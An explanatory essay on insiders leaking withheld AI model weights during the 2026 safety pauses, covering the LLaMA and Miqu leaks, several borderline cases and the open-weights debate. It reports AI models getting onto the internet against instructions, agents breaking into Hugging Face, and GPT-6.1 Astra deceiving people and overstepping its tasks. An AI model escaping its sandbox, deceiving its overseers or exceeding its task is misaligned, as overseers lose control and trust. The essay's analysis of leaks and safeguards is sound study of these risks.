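# Insiders who oppose an AI pause and the leaking of withheld model weights

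## Withheld models, pauses and the people who can reach them

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes finish a model but keep it from the public because they think it is unsafe, want more time to test it, or have promised to slow down. During such a pause, the model remains a file on the company's computers, and a fair number of people can reach that file or the systems around it. Some of them may think the pause is a mistake. If one of them published the file, the company could not get it back, and the pause would be over for that model. This became a practical concern in 2026, when OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both halted or delayed work on their most capable models over safety concerns.

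A *pause* is a deliberate halt or delay by one or more developers in training, using or releasing AI models. A *withheld model* is a trained model whose developer has decided not to release it, or not yet. An *insider* is anyone with authorised access to the model or to the systems that hold it, whether or not the developer employs them. An insider *leaks* a model by making its weights public without permission, and commits *theft* by taking them for themselves, for a rival employer or for a state. The motives tend to differ, since a thief usually gains by keeping the model scarce, while a leaker wants everyone to have it.

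### Weights, and why a release is final

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very long list of numbers called *weights*. During training, a computer adjusts these billions of numbers, and their final values hold what the model has learned. Running the model means doing arithmetic with the weights on each new piece of text, so a person who has the file of weights, suitable software and enough hardware has the whole model. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2025, has a trillion weights. Few people own machines that can run a model that large, but many companies and most governments could buy or rent them.

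Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic ordinarily don't have access to the weights of the companies' main models. They send requests over the internet to machines that the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, block requests, close accounts, or take the model offline. When Anthropic discovered people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned and reported their accounts. It could do so partly because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If someone runs the weights on their own machines, the developer has no account to close and can't see their requests.

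Other safeguards are part of the weights, because developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who copies the file gets that training with it, but can then alter it. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on an *open-weight* model, one whose weights anyone can download, are "effectively meaningless". He compared such a model to a helper "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with". This freedom also has legitimate uses. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data. Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the guardrails on closed models had flagged the work as an attack and blocked it.

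Every download of a model's published weights is a complete copy that keeps working whether or not the developer approves. A company can correct a fault in a model on its own servers for all users at once, but it cannot fix copies that other people have downloaded. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, indefinitely postponed the company's open-weight model in July 2025 for further safety tests, he wrote that nobody can recall weights once they are out, a remark relayed from TechCrunch in Liberal.gr's *OpenAI*. Altman controlled that release and could delay it, whereas a leaker makes the irreversible choice for the developer, possibly before safety tests are finished.

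### What there is to leak

How much an insider could leak depends on how far the model's training has progressed. Developers first train a model to predict an enormous body of text, a phase called *pretraining*. They then train it further, mainly by *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that pretraining creates the underlying abilities and the later techniques mostly draw them out. He grants that the line between the phases can blur.

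If a developer has put off pretraining, the new model has no weights to leak, though an insider could still take older models or the code for the next one. During a halt to reinforcement learning, the pretrained weights already exist and an insider could leak them. They would make a poor product, but if Pachocki is right, they hold much of the model's ability, and they may lack the later training that teaches a model to behave.

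After training a model, a company may use it internally for months before releasing it, or without planning to release it at all. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported from more than two dozen sources that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. A leak would matter most for these models. Some internal copies also have fewer restrictions than a public product would, because researchers who evaluate models often use "helpful-only" versions without the usual guardrails (Transformer, *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*). If such a copy leaked, it would lack protections that the developer had meant to add before release.

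Some models go next to chosen customers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in September 2026, then to paying subscribers and programmers over the following days, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Such customers normally get the model's answers but not its weights. Developers do sometimes share the weights with selected outsiders, and two of the best-known leaks, LLaMA in 2023 and Miqu in 2024, began that way.

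A company can release a model as a service or as open weights. When OpenAI releases a model like Astra, it offers a service and keeps the weights on machines it controls. When Moonshot releases a Kimi model, it publishes the weights. A leak during a pause therefore does more than launch a model early, because it turns a model that the company meant to offer as a service, if at all, into an open-weight one.

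### The holds of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped its staff from using an unreleased model that was already famous for its mathematics. During a test, the model had got onto the internet against instructions and posted its results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. An OpenAI safety researcher said the company improved its safeguards and then let staff use the model again. According to Transformer, OpenAI seems to have disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened, so only insiders could have had an opinion about it before then.

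A broader halt followed, which OpenAI announced on 18 August. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI attributed the pause to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's own safety rules. The largest reinforcement learning run it had planned stayed on hold after the two weeks. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued, and that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

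Anthropic had taken the opposite position four days earlier, saying that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. By the end of the month it had nonetheless paused some of its training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, though this kind of pause does not withhold a finished model.

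OpenAI's second pause was shorter and covered more. On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, but not its less capable ones, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Security work continued, and some of it required AI agents. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape its restricted environments, and it repaired the previously unknown flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after eleven days. The public learned of the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*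 (2026).

During that pause OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on tests of alignment, meaning whether a system behaves as its makers intend. Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) reports that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to overstep its task. Of all the holds, this comes nearest to the case of a finished model that staff can reach and the public cannot. The rest of the Astra line was unaffected, and on 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in its place, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). That release, about seven weeks after the cancellation, would have removed most of the reason to leak GPT-6.1.

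In the most recent hold, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had moved pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The purpose was to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment" (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that he may extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Current Claude models stayed on sale, and smaller-scale internal research continued, as Amodei conceded in his notes (UA.News, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*).

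Press accounts disagree about whether Anthropic also stopped releasing models it had already trained. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, and Rojas describe a delay to pretraining. A CNN wire story, carried in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company is also pausing the general release of new advanced models. The difference matters less for the risk of a leak than it seems to, because if Mills's sources are right, Anthropic already held a stronger model than it sold. The wire story also mentions a new rule under which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research its successors.

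Neither company has said that it will stop publishing frontier models altogether, according to Infobae (2026), though Mills found staff at both debating whether to reserve future ones for internal use. The 2026 pauses lasted days or weeks, so an impatient insider only had to wait for the release. If a company never released a model, waiting would not help a dissenter, and the weights would stay accessible to a changing staff for years.

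### The circles of insiders

Researchers work most closely with the models, training and testing them and often handling versions without guardrails. Engineers keep the training runs and the customer service going, and some need access to the machines that store the weights. Security staff monitor both groups and may hold wide permissions to do so. People's roles change during a pause. For its November delay, Anthropic began moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models to work such as alignment. Rojas describes the teams they were leaving as dedicated to pushing the frontier. Their permissions may have to change with their jobs.

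Contractors and cloud companies can also have access to withheld models. Contractors may do much the same work as employees but have weaker ties to the firm. OpenAI sells Astra through Amazon's cloud service as well as its own, and such hosting can put a copy of the weights on hardware that another company owns. A growing number of outside testers have access too. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses, The Straits Times reported. Amodei wants the law to give independent assessors the same access inside a company as its employees have. This would let outsiders check that a pause is real, but it would also increase the number of people who could break it.

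Early customers are probably the largest group with access to a withheld model, but most can only query it. Those customers could describe or misuse the model, but they have no weights to leak. The number of people who know a model exists is therefore a poor guide to the number who could leak its weights, which may be far smaller.

No employee of an AI laboratory is publicly known to have leaked weights to defeat a pause. Transformer warns that a malicious insider could hand weights to a foreign government, but that is a concern about the future, and it would be theft rather than a leak. Most of the internal dissent that journalists have reported comes instead from staff who fear that executives will release too much.

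The absence of cases deserves some weight, because a successful leak would be public even if the leaker's name and motive were not, whereas theft can stay hidden for years. But the record is short. OpenAI's first safety pause dates from August 2026, and by early December no halt to training had lasted much more than a few weeks, so few people have yet had both a strong reason to break a pause and the time to act on it.

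## Models that got out: LLaMA, Miqu and what counts as a leak

Developers have lost control of model weights even with no pause in force. The two best-documented cases are LLaMA, a family of models that Meta shared with researchers in 2023, and Miqu, a model that the French company Mistral had given to a few customers before it appeared online in January 2024. The press also uses "leak" for incidents in which the weights never left the developer's machines. Those incidents carry different risks, so the term needs a definition.

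### Three conditions

A model leak occurs when someone with authorised access to the weights makes them available to the public without permission.

A leak is the release of model weights, without permission, by someone whom the company or one of its partners trusted with access. A hacker who gets past the company's defences is therefore not a leaker, and neither is an engineer at Moonshot who uploads a new Kimi model as part of their job. Permission has to come from whoever is entitled to give it, and who that is can be hard to settle if several organisations built the model together.

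Because the weights must become public, the definition leaves out theft, spying and confidential disclosure. Two OpenAI cases fall outside it because neither made a model public. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Around the same time, OpenAI parted with three researchers who had allegedly passed confidential information to a safety organisation, according to CBS News's *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

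The definition of a leak does not depend on motive. The public ends up with the same file whether someone leaks a model on principle, to show off or to get even with an employer. In practice, the motive is also what outsiders are least likely to learn.

### LLaMA, 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from about 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta said that the 13-billion version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on many standard tests. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* pointed out that this version could run on a single data-centre chip, which anyone could rent for a few dollars an hour. That made it useful to people who could not afford to run a larger model.

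Meta published the code for running LLaMA but gave the weights only to applicants it approved. It considered applications case by case from academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories. The licence allowed only non-commercial use, which Meta said was to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse", as quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were more restrictive at the time and let outsiders use their newest models only through websites and programming interfaces.

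On 3 March, a week after Meta announced LLaMA, its files were circulating as a torrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another instead of from a company's servers. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* traced them to a user called "llamanon", who had posted the smallest and largest models on the anonymous forum 4chan, in a thread about role-playing with chatbots. Someone then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, to "save bandwidth". The proposal also included Meta's application form, which the magazine took as a joke about having to apply. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer who compared the torrent with Meta's official files, told The Verge that they matched.

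Nobody has publicly identified llamanon. Analytics India Magazine claimed that the leaker had left a unique identifier code, meant for tracing leakers, in the files. The reports in Vice and The Verge don't mention such a code, and Meta refused to discuss the origin of the leak with The Verge. If the magazine was right, Meta may have known whose copy it was and decided not to say.

This gap makes it slightly uncertain whether LLaMA meets the condition of authorised access. An approved researcher may have posted the files or given them to a friend who did. Llamanon may also have obtained them with a false application, which would be closer to fraud than to a breach of trust. Meta said only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", which could equally describe a dishonest applicant or the thousands of people who skipped the form and used the torrent. An approved recipient is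 the most likely source, because Meta had just sent the files to such people and nobody has reported a break-in. No evidence points to Meta's own staff.

The motive is also unclear. The forum thread and the joke about bandwidth suggest somebody who wanted to share the model for fun and found the application process silly. But the person who proposed the link on GitHub may not have been llamanon, and a joke is weak evidence of what anyone believed.

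#### Meta's response

Meta defended its release strategy, and Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that it would keep sharing LLaMA with approved researchers. On 6 March, Meta also sent Hugging Face takedown requests for copies of the model, in which it called the uploads unauthorised distribution and copyright infringement. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member osanseviero invited Meta and one of the uploaders to explain their positions in public. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned users against uploading the weights, and the company complied with Meta's requests.

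Two weeks later Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a program, posted by a user, that downloaded LLaMA from another source. Meta (2023) asserted that most of the copies other users had made of the program infringed its rights as much as the original did. GitHub applied the notice to the original and all its copies, 403 in total. These measures worked against companies that host files and respond to legal letters, but they could not remove the torrent or the copies on people's own computers.

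In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023). They put "leak" in quotation marks and blamed Meta, which they said "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". They also complained that Meta had done little to stop the model from helping with crime. They said LLaMA wrote a message from someone posing as a relative in need of money, which ChatGPT had refused to do. They acknowledged that open models let outsiders find and fix flaws, and that they keep a few large firms from dominating the field.

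The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting them use the model on Meta's machines instead of sending out the files. Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but told a staff meeting that Meta was still committed to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*.

The senators had a point that Meta could have predicted LLaMA would get out, since every approved researcher held a complete copy and only one of them needed to pass it on. But it was still a leak, because Meta had a rule against sharing the weights, and expecting someone to break a rule is different from giving them permission.

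#### What people did with the weights

Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study claims about AI, replied that others had long predicted a wave of malicious use and that nobody seemed to have documented one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was less worried about LLaMA itself than about the trend. He wrote that each new model in circulation meant "rolling the dice" on a dangerous feature, because the abilities of such models were largely unknown, as reported in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*.

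LLaMA's smallest version needed close to 30 gigabytes of graphics memory at first, but within days hobbyists had compressed it enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and one researcher ran it on an ordinary processor at several words a second. Stanford researchers retrained the 7-billion-parameter version to follow instructions, creating Alpaca. They reported that it performed about as well as one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models and had cost little to make. Meta had approved access for institutions like Stanford, so Alpaca is weak evidence of what the leak added.

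The senators' list of misuses, written three months after the leak, had two examples from LLaMA. People had used it to write profiles and automate chats on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford had withdrawn Alpaca shortly after release because it gave false and troubling answers. These are minor harms, and the senators had every reason to cite worse ones if they knew of any. But three months is a short time, and Meta could not monitor private copies.

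The leak didn't turn Meta against openness. Guzman (2023), in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate*, reported that the company would continue its open research practices, and in July 2023 it published the weights of a successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use, including most businesses. Stella Biderman, who directed the research group EleutherAI, had feared the opposite effect, telling The Verge that ignoring the terms on which people share technology would "make it harder for people to release things". But Meta had favoured openness before the leak too, so the leak may have made no difference to its plans.

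### Miqu, 2024

Mistral had built its reputation on small, capable open-weight models, which it sometimes released by posting a torrent link with little explanation. It also kept some models unpublished. VentureBeat reported that around 28 January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and that an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link on 4chan the same day.

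People who tried the model noticed that it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. In early tests it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open-weight model, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 scored higher, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, wondered whether the name stood for "Mistral quantized". Others suspected that Mistral had put the model out itself as a stunt, given how it liked to release models.

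Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed in a post on 31 January, reproduced by Dataconomy, that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked Miqu. It was an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

Miqu meets all three conditions. The employee worked for a firm that Mistral had supplied with the model, Mistral had not authorised a public release, and anyone could download the files. Mensch called the release a leak in the same sentence in which he said Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", by which he appears to have meant among its customers. He named neither the employee nor the firm. The only evidence of a motive is his description of the employee as "over-enthusiastic". The word suggests that the person admired the model and wanted others to have it, but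 it was also convenient for a chief executive who preferred to make light of the affair.

#### Compression and the watermark

The leaked copy was *quantised*, meaning that somebody had rounded the weights to save space. At the usual 16 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes. miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* page on Hugging Face listed three files of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes, or roughly three to six bits per weight. The rounding reduces accuracy somewhat, but it lets a large model run on a well-equipped home computer.

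People built on the model despite its compression. Another user converted it back to a 16-bit format, which is easier to work with, but this cannot restore the digits lost in rounding. Hugging Face's *miqu 1 103b GGUF* describes a larger model assembled from overlapping blocks of this converted version, with 120 layers instead of the original 80. The larger model's maker credited Mistral with the "original (unreleased) model" and advised readers to use the company's newer official models.

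The copy was also *watermarked*, meaning that it contained a hidden pattern by which Mistral could recognise it. Such a pattern can be in the weights or in the model's responses to particular inputs. Mensch didn't say which kind Mistral had used, or whether each customer's copy had its own mark. Separate marks would let Mistral trace a leaked file to the customer that had received it, rather than just confirm that the file came from Mistral.

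Mensch knew within three days that the leaker worked for a customer, which fits the idea that each customer's copy had its own watermark. But Mistral had only a few such customers and could have asked them, or the leaker's employer could have admitted the leak. The watermark probably helped trace the file, but how much is not public.

The watermark did not prevent the leak or limit its spread, since people could copy, run and modify the file as if it were unmarked. It could have deterred the employee only if they knew about it beforehand, and nobody has said whether they did. The same is true of the identifier code that Analytics India Magazine reported in LLaMA. After a leak, though, a traceable copy can clear the other customers and the developer's own staff of suspicion.

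#### What Mistral did next

Mistral treated the leak very differently from Meta and didn't ask Hugging Face to remove the files. Instead, Mensch proposed a change to the model's page under the title *Might consider attribution*. Hugging Face has kept the proposal and the replies, in which users congratulated him on the publicity, asked for the uncompressed weights and suggested a licence called "apache-2.0-but-leaked", after a common open-source licence. About ten months later the files were still there.

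Mistral had less reason than most companies to fight the leak. Mensch said it had made good progress since training the model, many of its admirers were the same people who were downloading Miqu, and a takedown would not have recovered the copies. Yet the leak did not persuade Mistral to publish its best model. Four weeks later it launched a stronger one, Mistral Large, as a paid service and kept the weights private. By March 2025 its emphasis had shifted again. Goldman (2025) reported in *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source* that Mensch was presenting openness as Mistral's way to beat richer competitors.

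### Cases at the border

#### Stable Diffusion 1.5

In October 2022, a dispute over Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions, raised the question of what counts as permission to release a model. Researchers at Runway, which makes video tools, and at a university in Munich had developed the model with computing power from Stability AI. Stability had published an earlier version in August but was holding back version 1.5. Daniel Jeffries, its chief information officer, wrote that regulators and members of the public had urged the company to do more to prevent illegal and harmful uses.

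Runway published the weights of version 1.5 on Hugging Face anyway. Stability asked for their removal and called the release a leak of its intellectual property. Cristóbal Valenzuela, Runway's chief executive, replied that the model continued research by Runway's staff and their Munich colleague, and that the release breached nobody's rights. He also thanked Stability for donating the computing. Stability soon withdrew its request.

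Runway had access to the weights and made them public, so whether this counts as a leak depends on whether it needed Stability's permission. Stability dropped its claim, which suggests that Runway had the right to release the model. Stability could delay the release only while Runway, its partner, went along with it.

#### The Sora protest

In November 2024 a group of artists testing Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, set up a public web page where anyone could make videos with it. They explained their motives in an open letter. They accused OpenAI of using hundreds of artists as unpaid testers and publicity, and objected that participants needed its approval to share what they made. They said they were not against AI as a tool for art. OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary.

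The artists had authorised access to Sora but no permission to share it with the public. They shared use of the model and not its weights, so OpenAI was able to cut off access after about three hours, and the public could not use Sora again until OpenAI released it about two weeks later. Meta and Mistral could not have cut off access to LLaMA or Miqu, because people had already downloaded the weights.

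#### Claude Mythos

The third borderline case involved a model its developer had restricted because it was dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited number of large firms, about 40 according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic had found that the model was very good at discovering security flaws in software, and it wanted those firms to strengthen their defences before hackers had a similar model.

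Bloomberg then reported that a handful of people in a private online group had been using Mythos since the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group had relied partly on that person's permissions. The Next Web reported that the group collected information about unreleased AI models and showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. According to tportal's *Anthropic priznao*, they had not used Mythos for cyberattacks and were more interested in playing with it than in causing trouble. In a statement to CBS News, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating and said it had found no sign of a compromise beyond the contractor's environment (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*).

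The group used the model without taking its weights and kept its access private, so "unauthorised use with an insider's help" is a more accurate description than "leak", the word headlines used. Such use can still do harm, because one person with access to Mythos could have searched for flaws in other people's software, but Anthropic can end the use by closing the account.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought this kind of incident was almost inevitable. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access. That is a good argument about misuse of the service, but most of those people could not reach the weights.

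### The cases compared

The table lists what is known about each incident. Only LLaMA and Miqu are leaks as defined above, and LLaMA qualifies on the assumption that an approved recipient was the source.

| Case | Who had access | Who released what | Evidence of motive | Why the developer restricted it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2022 | Runway, Stability AI and research partners | Runway published the weights | Runway claimed the model as its own research | Stability wanted more safeguards against misuse | Stability demanded removal, then backed down |
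| LLaMA, 2023 | Approved researchers | "llamanon", unidentified, posted the weights | Slight: a role-play thread and a joke about the application form | To prevent misuse and keep use non-commercial | Takedowns, a senators' letter, wide reuse; Meta later opened Llama 2 |
| Miqu, 2024 | A few early customers | A customer's employee posted compressed weights | Mensch's word "over-enthusiastic" | Mistral had supplied it to selected customers only | No takedown; users adapted the model |
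| Sora, 2024 | Invited artists and other testers | Some of the artists opened their access to the public | An open letter about unpaid work and control | OpenAI was still testing it | OpenAI cut off access within hours |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Selected companies and contractors | Nobody released it; a private group used it | Reported curiosity about unreleased models | Fear that hackers would exploit it | Anthropic investigated |

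As far as anyone knows, both leaks came from outside the developer. Meta and Mistral had given complete copies of their models to other organisations and relied on everyone there with access not to leak them. The two cases are weak evidence about whether a developer's own employees would leak weights. Employees may be monitored more closely and have more to lose, but they can also access newer models.

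Neither leaker defied a pause. Meta was trying to get LLaMA to more researchers, and Mistral was already working on something better than Miqu. These cases therefore don't prove that staff will rebel when a company holds a model back. Nobody knows how many restricted models have stayed private, so we cannot estimate from two leaks how often such models get out.

The mild consequences of these leaks are also a poor guide to the effects of a future one. LLaMA and Miqu were modest models by 2026 standards, and their developers had restricted them for reasons much less serious than fear of a catastrophe. Both companies also favored openness enough to tolerate the leaks. Someone considering leaking a model withheld for its hacking ability could argue that the disaster predicted for LLaMA never came, but that comparison would leave out the danger that led the developer to withhold the newer model.

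Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the closest of these cases to a broken pause, because Stability wanted to wait for safety reasons and Runway went ahead. Runway released it openly under its own name, and Stability chose not to contest Runway's claim to the model. Developers who build a model together need to agree in advance on who may withhold it.

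## The conviction that model weights should be public

An insider might leak a withheld model because they believe that powerful AI should be available to everyone. A leaker would probably like to claim this motive, though nobody knows whether it moved the people behind LLaMA and Miqu. The reasoning has three premises:

1. Wide access to model weights is better than control by a few.
2. This is true of the model that the developer is withholding.
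3. An employee who believes this may therefore break a duty of confidence and publish the weights.

Much of the AI industry accepts some version of the claim that model weights should be widely available. Further argument is needed to show that a company should release a particular model it has withheld, and that an employee may release the model without permission if the company should have done so.

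### Wide access or control by a few

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the most widely supported recent case for openness. In this letter, dated 24 July, technology companies urged US policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models after Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and Palantir signed at the launch, and Google and OpenAI joined later, according to Shivam, in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*. Anthropic did not sign. The letter had 25 signatures at first, according to the State of AI, and 235 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about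 AI development*.

Much of the letter is about economics. Small firms, universities and public institutions can build on an open-weight model without training their own or paying top prices for every task. They keep control of their data, and they can go on using the model if its developer goes out of business or raises its prices. The savings can be large. Revolut, a European online bank, said its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*

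The signatories also argued that openness makes AI safer. Closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. With open weights, many researchers can look for a model's flaws, and people defending computer systems can use tools as good as the attackers'. The best evidence for this is Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in. After closed models refused to help, Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruding agents' actions.

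The argument most likely to persuade someone to leak weights is about power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change told MIT Technology Review that the clearest reason for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Libertarians worry about governments as well as companies. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that a top-down approach to AI could let a government interfere with access to information.

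Amodei replied to the letter in a post for Anthropic on 27 July. He agreed with much of it, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. But he rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for such dangers before release, and accepted that this would work only if China took part.

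Much of the disagreement is about whether a given ability helps attackers or defenders more, and the answer may differ between fields. A model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owners repair them. Nobody can repair the human immune system in the same way, so a model that helps design a virus could give the attacker a long head start.

The signatories' comparison with open-source software is also weaker than it looks. When volunteers find a bug in a shared program, the people at risk can install the corrected version. If researchers discover that an open-weight model is good at planning attacks, a safer version helps only if the attackers switch to it. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, told a conference in Lisbon that visible flaws in open models can also be fixed, in reply to an Anthropic executive who had said that such models carry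 "more risk by definition". Gilbert's point holds for flaws that endanger a model's own users, but fixes don't help much against users who want the dangerous ability.

The Hugging Face case shows that defenders sometimes need a model that won't refuse to look at an attack, but not that they need the strongest unreleased model, since a public one was enough. In August Z.ai released that model's successor, GLM-5.3. The next month Anthropic published a report calling GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it.

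Both sides have money at stake. Forlini was "not buying" the companies' high-minded explanations. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and firms that build products on other companies' models want cheaper ones. Anthropic competes with open models, and Amodei acknowledged that people had accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. These interests don't show who is right, but they make 235 corporate signatures weak evidence of a shared belief in openness.

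#### What a leak would add

Even someone who accepts the case for openness has reason to expect a leak to do less good than a lawful release. A start-up, hospital or university that used leaked weights would risk legal trouble, as was clear when Meta sent takedown notices over LLaMA, and companies that host models would probably refuse to offer them. A leak would therefore shut out some of the people whom the letter's signatories most want to help, while hobbyists and anyone willing to ignore the law, including criminals, would have full use of the weights.

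A leak is also an unreliable way to spread power. Amodei has argued that open models only partly reduce the concentration of power, because people still need computing power to train and run them (reported in Fortune, 2026). Those with the most computing power, including authoritarian governments, would gain the most from a leaked frontier model. Amodei's greatest fear is that such a government will use AI to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. An insider who hates the idea of a few people controlling AI should therefore worry about who could make the most use of the leaked weights.

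### Whether the argument covers the withheld model

A company may withhold a model for commercial reasons alone. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that AI developers do not publish even their older models, partly because they fear *distillation*, which means training one model to imitate another. The case for openness is strongest when thorough tests have found a model withheld for commercial reasons to be harmless. Researchers and small firms would benefit from having the weights, and a leak would mainly hurt the company. But the public usually loses little from secrecy, since people can pay to use the model or a similar one.

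A model withheld for its hacking ability is a different case. Supporters of open weights say that defenders need good models, and Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview gave one to defenders first. A leak would have given it to everyone on the same day, including people planning attacks, and the chosen firms would have lost any time they had left to fix vulnerabilities.

For biological capability, a delay may have to be much longer. Software companies can release a fix in days, so a few months' head start is worth having. If Amodei is right that defences against an engineered virus take years, a short delay would do little good, and the developer might have to withhold the weights indefinitely. In that case, an insider could not excuse a leak by saying the model would come out eventually.

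GPT-6.1 Astra falls between these cases, because OpenAI cancelled it for deceiving people and overstepping its tasks. A supporter of openness could reasonably argue that outside researchers should study such a model. Supervised access would allow that, and a public release would also let people use the model who had no interest in studying it.

#### Doubting the official reason

An employee who has heard managers talk about revenue all year might easily conclude that safety is an excuse for withholding the weights. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe says that many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held". But he sees a conflict of interest, because cheaper open-weight models threaten the companies calling for caution.

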